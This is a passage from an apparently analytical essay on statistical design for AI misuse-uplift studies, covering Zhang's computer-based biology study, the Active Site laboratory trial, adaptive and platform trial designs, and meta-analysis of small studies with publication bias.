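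Randomizing tasks makes this kind of selection easier because participants can withhold particular tasks as well as decline to take part. AI might halve the time a developer needs for a third of their tasks and make no difference to the rest. If the developer keeps that third out of the trial to be sure of having AI for it, the trial will show no effect, however many tasks it includes. METR is now redesigning the study. In a misuse study, researchers can assign the tasks so that participants can't withhold any, but may still struggle to recruit people willing to give up AI.

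### Zhang's 57 novices

Zhang's study of computer-based biology problems used both designs. Ten people with degrees in subjects such as English and film, and no science or engineering background, answered questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did a single longer task, either with AI or with only the internet. People with AI could use several models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received about a third of their messages.

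The tasks came from eight benchmarks, and AI helped on seven. The table gives average scores for some of them.

| Task set | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5% | 28% |
| Work with human pathogens | 10% | 41% |
| One of three biology coding tasks | 17% | 78% |
| Long virology task | 58% | 53% |

AI didn't help on the long virology task. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper beforehand, which they think left AI less to add. They had also accidentally omitted a required section from the instructions.

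The overall figure of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, although Zhang describes it as a 4.16-fold increase in accuracy. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to a 3.5-fold increase.

The headcount of 57 is a misleading guide to precision because ten people supplied nearly nine-tenths of the answers. Zhang's counts of tasks and of participants per task imply about 394 answers from the ten non-technical novices and 60 from the other 47 participants. Alternating conditions removes much of the noise from the novices' differing abilities, but ten people are too few to show much about how AI's effect varies among novices. The finding that AI helped is still secure, because even if the true standard error were twice the published one, the interval would run from about 1.6 to 11.

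Repeated counting also affects another prominent result, that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. The percentages reported for that condition all fit a total of 77, which is more people than the whole study had. Some participants must have been counted more than once, perhaps once for each benchmark they worked on.

The design has other weaknesses, several of which Zhang acknowledges:

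- The ten novices alternated in a fixed pattern instead of at random, so they could know which condition came next.
- Anything they learned from AI could have helped them later without it, which would make the uplift look smaller.
- Some participants found questions from two public benchmarks online, and the researchers couldn't rule out that people in the control condition used AI outside the study's platform.
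- Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, although only 11% of participants used it and the researchers found no significant impact on the results.

Odds ratios cause a further difficulty for any study that adjusts for ability, because the odds ratio for a whole population isn't an average of the odds ratios at each ability level. Suppose half of the participants are strong and half are weak. AI raises the success rate from 50% to 80% among the strong and from 5% to 17.4% among the weak, an odds ratio of 4 in both groups. In the combined sample, success rises from 27.5% to 48.7%, an odds ratio of only 2.5. Neither figure is biased, but the 4 describes the change in odds for people of a given ability, while the 2.5 describes the change for the whole population.

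An adjusted odds ratio can therefore be larger than an unadjusted one from an identical study. If Zhang's 4.16 comes from a model that adjusts for differences between people and questions, it isn't directly comparable with an odds ratio calculated from raw counts. Risk differences don't have this problem. In the example, strong participants gain 30 percentage points and weak ones gain 12.4, and the whole sample gains the average of the two, 21.2. Researchers can keep the precision of an adjusted model and still report a risk difference. They use the model to predict every participant's chance of success with and without AI, average each set of predictions, and subtract the average without AI from the average with it.

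## Interim analyses and adaptive designs when models change quickly

Better designs reduce the number of people a study needs, but most misuse studies would still have to grow. Larger studies usually take longer, and developers keep releasing new models in the meantime. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published its results six months later. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) later analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice. They also report that newer models give accurate advice more often, so the trial's result may no longer apply.

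When models change quickly, researchers can use an adaptive design, in which they look at the data during the study and may stop it, enlarge it or change its arms, following rules they set in advance.

### When the model changes during a trial

The AI arm of the Active Site trial received GPT-5 on the 28th of 39 working days and Claude Opus 4.1 on the 35th. Paskov and colleagues explain that when new models reach everyone in the AI arm at once, the comparison between the arms can remain valid, but it measures the effect of a changing set of models. Suppose the older models would have raised success by 5 percentage points and GPT-5 by 15, and the benefit built up evenly over the sessions. The estimated uplift would then have been about 8 points, which is too high for the older models and too low for GPT-5.

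Silent changes to a model are worse because, if an update reaches some participants before others, people in the same arm are using different systems without the researchers knowing. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing more requests during the planning of a study, although its name stayed the same.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version and checking whether any changes affect the conclusions. Fixing the version gives a clear result for one model, but that model may be out of date by the time the study ends. Researchers could instead move everyone in the AI arm to the new model, which keeps the study current but makes the result harder to interpret. They could also randomly give the new model to half of the AI arm, although each half would then be small.

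### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

If a study will take months, researchers may want to run an interim analysis to check partway through whether the AI is clearly helping. Using the ordinary significance threshold at each check raises the false alarm rate.

If a study runs a one-sided test at the 5% level when half the participants have finished and again at the end, and the AI has no effect, the chance of a false positive is 5% at the first look and another 3% at the second look alone. The total is 8% rather than 10% because both looks use the first half of the data. With five equally spaced looks, the rate rises to about 13%, or 14% for a two-sided test. Researchers who kept recruiting indefinitely and tested after every participant would eventually report uplift from a model that provides none.

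Alpha spending prevents this by dividing the 5% false-positive rate among the looks. O'Brien-Fleming boundaries allocate little of it to early looks, while Pocock boundaries apply the same threshold at every look. The table compares them for a study that looks halfway and at the end, and has 80% power to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. The last two columns show the average study size, allowing for early stopping.

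| Rule | p-value needed halfway | p-value needed at the end | Maximum people per arm | Average per arm, effect of 0.4 | Average per arm, no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One look, at the end | None | 5% | 77 | 77 | 77 |
| O'Brien-Fleming | 0.9% | 4.7% | 79 | 68 | 79 |
| Pocock | 3.0% | 3.0% | 87 | 66 | 86 |

O'Brien-Fleming boundaries suit most uplift studies better because they raise the maximum sample size by only two people per arm and barely change the final significance threshold. They also make early stopping likely when the effect is large, with about an 88% chance of stopping halfway if the true effect were 0.8.

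A study that stops early tends to exaggerate the effect, for the same reason that significant results from small studies do. Under the O'Brien-Fleming rule, the study can stop halfway only if the AI arm leads by at least 0.53 standard deviations. If the true effect is 0.4, any study that stops then will overestimate it by about a third or more.

### Stopping because uplift looks unlikely

Researchers can also stop for futility, when the study has little chance of finding uplift. To judge this, they calculate the study's conditional power, which is the chance of a significant final result given the data so far and an assumed true effect. If the two arms in the 77-per-arm study have the same average result halfway through, the conditional power is 28% if the true effect is 0.4 and 1% if there is no effect.

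One possible rule is to stop the study if the conditional power for an effect of 0.4 falls below 20%. At the halfway point, this happens when the AI arm trails by more than about 0.06 standard deviations. The rule would stop 39% of studies of harmless models early and reduce power by less than half a percentage point. It can't raise the false alarm rate, because it only removes chances to declare uplift.

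In a safety study, however, researchers can easily misread a futility stop as evidence that the model is safe. With half the participants, the standard error is 0.23 standard deviations instead of 0.16, so the study can rule out only larger effects than the full study could. People may also need weeks to learn how to use the AI, in which case an early comparison underestimates what they could eventually do. A developer who wants to show that a model is safe should stop early only if the upper limit on uplift is below the margin, using a stricter threshold at the interim analysis than at the final one.

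Alpha spending works best when researchers can plan the timing of their interim analyses. When they can't, they can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals updated as results arrive, with a 95% chance that every interval contains the true effect. Researchers can check the results at any time and stop for any reason, and the latest interval is still valid.

Confidence sequences remain valid however often the results are checked, but they are wider than ordinary confidence intervals. In a study with 77 people per arm, an ordinary 95% interval extends 0.32 standard deviations either way. One common type of confidence sequence extends 0.49 at best, and matching the ordinary interval would take about 2.4 times as many people. Confidence sequences also account only for chance, so if the developer updates the model halfway through, the interval is for an average effect over the old and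 new versions.

### Could a larger sample have rescued the Active Site trial?

In blinded sample-size re-estimation, researchers check the overall success rate during the study without separating the arms, then recalculate how many people they need. Because they can't see whether the AI is helping, the recalculation usually has little effect on the false positive rate. This method seems well suited to the Active Site trial, which lost statistical power because far fewer people succeeded than its designers had assumed.

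The trial's designers expected about 30% of all participants to complete the core tasks, and 6% did. If they had known the 6% rate in advance and still assumed that AI multiplied success by 2.15, they would have inferred success rates of about 3.7% without AI and 8.0% with it. Detecting that difference with 90% power takes about 510 people per arm, nearly seven times as many as planned.

The researchers had no practical way to recruit more participants in response to interim results, because they randomized all 153 people in a single batch and started everyone in the same week. The core outcome also came late. The average completion times imply that the nine successful participants took roughly 35 days on average, out of a 53-day period, so a check at the halfway point would probably have found few finishers or none, whether or not the study's plan was sound.

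Earlier tasks would have given conflicting signals. On the second day, so few people were passing the pipetting task that the researchers introduced an easier standard to let them move on, which was a warning that novices would struggle. But 62% of all participants eventually grew cells successfully, more than the 56% the designers had assumed, so a check based on that task would have suggested that the trial was on course. The problem was clearer in DNA assembly, where only 26% reached even the milestone, although the designers had assumed that 72% would succeed.

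Running the trial in batches could have revealed the low completion rate early. A first batch of 50 people would have produced about 15 finishers under the original assumptions, but only about three at the observed rate. The researchers could then have made the task easier before recruiting anyone else, which would have been cheaper than finding 1,000 people. But a second batch would have added at least eight weeks, and its participants would have started with GPT-5. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots or longer trials to avoid the problem, but both would also take more time.

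### Platform trials

A platform trial compares several treatments with one shared control arm. Researchers can add an AI arm when a developer releases a new model, and drop one when its result is clear or nobody uses that model any more. This design needs fewer participants, partly because researchers don't recruit a separate control arm for each model. The table assumes 76 people in every arm.

| Models tested | People in separate trials | People with a shared control arm |
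|---|---|---|
| 2 | 304 | 228 |
| 4 | 608 | 380 |
| 6 | 912 | 532 |

A larger control arm reduces the total number of participants further, because every comparison uses it. With four models, 114 controls and 57 people in each AI arm would give the same precision with 342 people in total. Fewer people would also practise dangerous tasks. But if the control arm happens to perform unusually poorly, every model will look helpful.

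This design would also show which model helped. In the Active Site trial, everyone in the AI arm could choose among models from three companies, so the result applies to those models as a group. Adding a model is straightforward, as Righetti says in his essay for METR, when the same recruits are given more models to choose from, but measuring each model separately takes more recruits.

The full saving requires the arms to run at the same time. If a new model joins a year into the trial, comparing its users with the whole control arm would include people who took part before the model existed, and conditions may have changed since then. Later participants arrive having learned more from chatbots, and the internet contains more AI-written instructions. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed thought that people's familiarity with LLMs could change enough in six months to affect how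 they perform.

Suppose 30% of the first 76 controls succeed, and conditions then improve so that 36% of the next 76 would succeed. A new model that gives no help is tested on 76 people during the second period.

| Controls used | Apparent uplift, on average | Standard error | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second period only | 0 points | 7.8 points | 5% |
| Both periods | 3 points | 6.7 points | 12% |
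| First period only | 6 points | 7.6 points | 20% |

Using both periods improves precision but more than doubles the false alarm rate. If the later recruits were weaker than the earlier ones, perhaps because the keenest volunteers joined first, using both periods would hide real uplift. Borrowing results from earlier studies carries a similar risk.

The safest comparison uses only controls recruited at the same time as the new arm. Researchers can gain some precision by also including earlier controls and estimating the change over time from arms that run in both periods, but they then have to assume that the change affected every arm equally. That assumption is doubtful in uplift studies, because practice with chatbots should help people in the AI arm more than people who aren't allowed to use them. Practice also complicates comparisons between models, since a 2026 arm may do better than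 a 2025 arm because its users are more skilled rather than because the model is better.

### A study for every release, two a year, or one that never stops

No public uplift study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used a planned adaptive design. Hong and colleagues ran a fixed trial and report no interim analysis. Zhang tested several models in one study, but not in separate arms that the researchers could add or drop. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for stopping rules set in advance, but these concern data quality problems, such as suspiciously fast answers or high dropout, rather than early evidence of uplift.

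Running a study for each release would answer developers' most important question, but is feasible only if the studies are small. Trials as large as Active Site's for all four frontier models launched during those eight weeks would have cost about $7.6 million, and the results would have come too late for the release decisions. Studies with 25 people per arm would be quicker but would often miss moderate uplift.

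Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year, which would show how well benchmarks and other cheap tests predict what people can do. He suggests that AI companies could fund the trials jointly, or that government AI safety institutes could run them. Two trials a year would cost about $3.8 million in total if each cost as much as the Active Site trial.

Tracking changes in uplift would be harder. On the cell-growing task, the standard error of the Active Site trial's estimate was about 8 percentage points. If researchers repeated the trial six months later with a new model, they could reliably detect only a change in uplift of about 27 points or more. Testing the old and new models in the same trial would lower that to about 19 points and would avoid mistaking improvements in users' skills for improvements in the model. Each regular trial should therefore include at least one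 model from the previous trial, as a platform design allows.

In a footnote, Righetti also raises the idea of a "continuous" trial, which would recruit new participants as new models appear. This would shorten the wait for evidence and keep an experienced team together. But frequent releases would divide the participants into small groups. If the trial recruited 25 people a month and moved to a new model every two months, each model would get 25 people in its AI arm and 25 controls. Even unlimited, perfectly comparable controls would lower the minimum detectable effect only from 0.70 to 0.50 standard deviations, because each model would still have just 25 users. A continuous trial would work better if it followed one or two important models for six months at a time.

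Of the three options, two platform trials a year seem the best use of a limited number of participants, with benchmarks run on each release and a quicker trial if those scores jump. The weakness is the gap between trials. A model released just after one trial has begun might not be tested for six months, and the result would take at least two more months.

Because of this delay, Righetti limits his proposal to releases that developers can reverse. For those, he thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. In the earlier example of 20 groups attempting an attack over a decade, an AI that raised each group's chance of success by 10 percentage points would add an average of 0.1 successful attacks during six months without extra safeguards. If the developer had published the model's weights and couldn't add safeguards later, the AI could add two successful attacks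 over the decade. Righetti also excludes cases where the stakes between trials are intolerably high or the wait is too long. For all the models he excludes, the trial has to finish before the release.

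## Combining the results of several small studies

When no single study can be large enough, researchers can run several small ones and combine the results in a meta-analysis. Three studies of 50 people could provide as much statistical power as one study of 150, but only if all three measure the same effect.

### Weighting studies by their precision

Pooling participants from several studies as if they were in one study can make AI appear to provide uplift when it has no effect. Suppose one study sets an easy task that half of people complete with or without AI, and has 40 people in its AI arm and 10 in its control arm. Another sets a hard task that a tenth complete either way, with 10 people in its AI arm and 40 in its control arm. In the pooled data, 21 of 50 people succeed with AI and 9 of 50 without it, although AI made no difference in either study. Researchers therefore compare the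 arms within each study, then average the differences.

In inverse-variance weighting, each study's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error:

combined effect = Σ(effect / SE²) / Σ(1 / SE²), with standard error 1/√Σ(1 / SE²).

The common-effect model assumes that every study estimates the same true effect. If three studies have 25 people per arm, each has a standard error of 0.283 standard deviations, and the combined estimate has a standard error of 0.163. The minimum detectable effect is then 0.41, the same as for a single study with 75 people per arm.

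The random-effects model lets the true effect differ between studies, as the Bayesian model of Hong and colleagues let it differ between tasks. Again, τ is the standard deviation of the true effects, so each study's variance becomes SE² + τ². If τ is 0.3, the minimum detectable effect of the three studies combined rises to 0.59. Even with unlimited participants in each, the three studies could not reliably detect an average effect below 0.43, because they would still cover only three of the many settings in which the effect might differ.

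### Why three studies are too few to measure variation

Nobody knows the true τ, and three results are too few to estimate it well. If τ is 0.3 and three studies have 25 people per arm, the usual estimate of τ will be zero 38% of the time because the results happen to agree closely. The standard test for variation between studies would detect the variation only 24% of the time. Even if three results vary exactly as much as chance predicts, the 95% upper limit on τ is about 1.2, which is larger than almost any plausible effect of AI. The limit would be 0.37 with ten such studies and 0.26 with twenty.

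Ignoring this uncertainty makes false positives more likely. If AI has no effect on average and τ is 0.3, a one-sided test at the 5% level on the three studies gives a false positive 13% of the time under the common-effect model and 8% of the time under the ordinary random-effects model.

The Hartung-Knapp method corrects for this. It calculates the standard error from how much the study results differ from one another, and uses the wider t distribution, with one fewer degree of freedom than there are studies. For studies of equal size, this is a t-test in which each study counts as one observation. The method returns the false alarm rate to 5% but considerably reduces power.

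| Studies with 25 per arm | Minimum detectable effect, one shared effect | τ = 0.3 and known | τ = 0.3, Hartung-Knapp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The method can also produce an interval that is far too narrow when three small studies happen to give almost identical results, so analysts often use the ordinary interval if it is wider.

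A Bayesian analysis can instead use a prior on τ. If the three studies find effects of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, the average is 0.4 under every method, but the intervals differ greatly in width.

| Method | 95% interval for the average effect |
|---|---|
| Common effect | 0.08 to 0.72 |
| Ordinary random effects | 0.06 to 0.74 |
| Hartung-Knapp | −0.35 to 1.15 |
| Bayesian, τ probably below 0.6 | −0.04 to 0.84 |
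| Bayesian, τ probably below 2 | −0.33 to 1.13 |

The first prior is useful only if 0.6 is a realistic ceiling, and three studies can't confirm that it is.

### How much human-AI experiments vary

Larger collections of experiments give some idea of a realistic τ. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with AI that predates chatbots. People with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same team, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers. It reports an average of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61) from 1,955 results in 420 papers.

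In both analyses, I², the share of the variation between results that chance doesn't explain, was about 93%. A high I² doesn't by itself mean that effects differ widely, because chance contributes little to the variation between large studies. If the true effects have a standard deviation (τ) of 0.3, I² is 53% when studies have 25 people per arm and 96% when they have 500.

Two narrower analyses report the variation between studies (τ) directly. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), which covers generative AI in mathematics teaching, finds an average effect of 0.52 and a τ of 0.42. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) finds an average effect of 0.14 for learning to program and a τ of 0.5, from 11 results. The mathematics figures imply that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.3 to 1.4, although the average is known to within about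 0.2. If misuse studies vary as much as the programming studies, three of them with 25 participants per arm could reliably detect only an average effect of 0.82 or more, even if τ were known.

Some of this variation comes from the task alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that kept the participant pool, the interface and the AI's accuracy the same across tasks. With AI, people's accuracy rose from 55% to 69% at spotting fake hotel reviews and from 81% to 90% at identifying birds. AI helped more with the reviews when measured in percentage points (14 against 9), but more with the birds when measured by odds ratio (2.1 against 1.8).

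### What an average of Zhang's study and the Active Site trial would mean

Zhang's study of computer-based biology questions and the Active Site trial both compared novices who had mid-2025 models with novices who had only the internet. Their reported results can't be pooled directly, because Zhang reports an odds ratio (4.16) and Hong and colleagues report a risk ratio (0.79) for the Active Site trial.

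Averaging the two directly would mix incompatible scales. For growing cells in the Active Site trial, the same counts give a risk ratio of 1.25 and an odds ratio of 1.79. If two studies had identical results but reported them differently, a careless analyst would find a disagreement. The conversion depends on the success rate without AI, p:

risk ratio = odds ratio / (1 − p + p × odds ratio).

Analysts average the logarithms of ratios so that a doubling in one study and a halving in another cancel out. The plain average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which would make AI look helpful.

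The Active Site result converts to an odds ratio of 0.78, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 3.0. The table shows what combining it with Zhang's result would imply, starting from success rates without AI of 6.6% in the laboratory and 5% on the computer.

| | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Laboratory success with AI | Accuracy on computer questions with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-effect average | 3.5 (2.2 to 5.4) | 20% | 15% |
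| Random-effects average | 2.0 (0.4 to 10) | 13% | 10% |
| Reported by the studies | – | 5% | 17% |

Neither average fits both kinds of task. The common-effect average is mostly Zhang's result, which gets 89% of the weight, and it predicts almost four times the laboratory success that Hong and colleagues observed. The random-effects average is too high for the laboratory and too low for the computer. With the Hartung-Knapp method, the upper end of the interval would be an odds ratio of about 76,000, a fair reflection of how little two studies can establish about an average over all tasks. (These figures ignore any adjustment for ability in Zhang's odds ratio.)

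The gap between the two results is unlikely to be due to chance alone (p ≈ 0.02), and the most likely reason for it is that the studies tested different kinds of tasks. *From Protocol to Pipette* describes the studies as complementary, with one measuring physical execution and the other knowledge and reasoning. Participants in both arms of the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation because hands-on skills may be easier to learn by watching.

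Differences in safeguards are a less convincing explanation. The Active Site trial switched off the models' safety classifiers, while Zhang's participants sometimes met refusals, which should have made Zhang's uplift smaller, not larger. AI use in the control arm doesn't explain the gap well either, because Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the network, while Zhang relied more on participants' honesty. The participants' backgrounds might matter, since half of the Active Site participants were from biological fields and may have had less to gain than Zhang's ten novices without scientific training.

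A third study could distinguish between these explanations better than any statistical model of the first two. *From Protocol to Pipette* suggests having a novice design an experiment with AI and trained staff or laboratory robots carry it out. If uplift were large in such a study, lack of physical skill would be the likely obstacle in the Active Site trial.

Other pairs of studies differ in ways that are harder to reason about. Experts told Paskov and colleagues that some control arms get only basic internet search while others get human experts or alternative software. An AI that adds a lot to a search engine may add nothing to a human expert, so an average over both designs doesn't estimate the AI's uplift over either one. Similarly, an average that includes 2023 chatbots will probably understate what current ones can do.

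### Studies that nobody publishes

A meta-analysis can include only the results that researchers can find. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with experts, nine were published, four were under review, and three were not expected to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. The share of unpublished studies is probably higher across all such studies, since people with secret results are less likely to agree to an interview.

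If researchers withhold results because they are not significant, the combined estimate will be too high. Suppose the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, every study has 25 people per arm, and researchers publish all the significant results but only a quarter of the rest. The published estimates would average 0.34. Adding more studies would narrow the confidence interval around this inflated estimate. With 20 published studies, the interval would run from about 0.22 to 0.47, which excludes the true effect.

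When small studies report larger effects than big ones, it is a warning sign that some studies may be missing. Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern in *AutoAnalysis*, although a standard method for filling in missing studies added none. They included only peer-reviewed papers, which would also exclude results published only in a system card.

For misuse studies, unpublished results could instead bias the average downward, because a company or government has the strongest security reasons to withhold a study that found a dangerous effect. If 13 public studies averaged 0.2 and three secret ones of the same size averaged 0.8, the average of all 16 would be 0.31. Outsiders can't correct for this without at least knowing that the secret studies exist, so a registry would be valuable even if it listed only each study's size, design and completion date.

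### Planning to combine studies from the start

In a prospective meta-analysis, several research groups agree on the question, the primary outcome and the analysis before any of them has results. Each group runs its own study, and the combined analysis includes every study regardless of its results. This prevents selective publication among these studies and makes their results easier to compare.

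Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed standard control conditions for common settings and shared task libraries built by many organisations. Vaccaro and colleagues had earlier asked for benchmark tasks, consistent incentives for participants and well-defined performance measures. Common measures matter because standardized effects depend on who takes part. A one-point gain is an effect of 1.0 among similar novices whose scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, but 0.5 in a mixed group with a standard deviation of 2 points.

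Sharing tasks and controls across studies could substantially lower the minimum detectable effect. Twelve studies with 25 people per arm, combined using the Hartung-Knapp method, have a minimum detectable effect of about 0.32 if τ is 0.3. If standardizing reduced τ to 0.1, it would fall to 0.23. Reaching 0.23 without standardizing would take about 21 studies, or 450 more people.

If every group uses the same task, however, the results may agree closely while sharing a flaw, such as a pass mark that almost nobody reaches. The low τ would then describe only that task, not misuse in general. A library should therefore contain several tasks for each skill, and more than one group should use each task, so that researchers can distinguish differences between tasks from differences between groups.

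Data on individual participants would help further by letting analysts apply one pass mark to every study, adjust for ability in the same way, and combine the few experts or high performers from each sample. Analysts could also handle studies in which nobody in the control arm succeeded, which leaves the odds ratio undefined. With 25 controls and a 4% success rate, there is a 36% chance of this happening. Analysts who have only published ratios must drop such a study or add imaginary successes, but those who have the counts can use a model designed for counts.

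Vaccaro and colleagues proposed an open repository with raw data and logs of what people asked the AI. That would be reckless for studies of biological misuse, because the logs may contain the dangerous information. The experts in the interview study suggested giving different audiences different levels of detail, with advisory boards to judge the hazard. Developers could also run the same analysis code on their own servers and release only the totals. A simple meta-analysis of success rates would need only the number of participants and the number of successes in each arm of each study.

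### When pooling is justified

Researchers can reasonably combine studies into a single average when the studies compare the same kind of AI access with the same kind of control, on tasks that need similar skills, and when they can account for every study that was started. They also need evidence that the effects are similar. Finding no significant variation among three studies isn't enough, because the test would rarely detect variation that exists. A better check is to leave out each study in turn and see whether the others predict its result, but this is informative only with perhaps ten or more studies.

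An average over studies can hide a large uplift on one dangerous task, just as an average over tasks can within a single study. A combined analysis should therefore report each study's own estimate and the range of effects to expect in a new setting.

Studies of different kinds can inform the same decision without being averaged. Paskov and colleagues recommend basing policy on several studies with complementary designs. For example, a developer worried about hands-on laboratory work could pool the Active Site trial with later trials of similar tasks, and use Zhang's result separately as evidence about the planning done before laboratory work.
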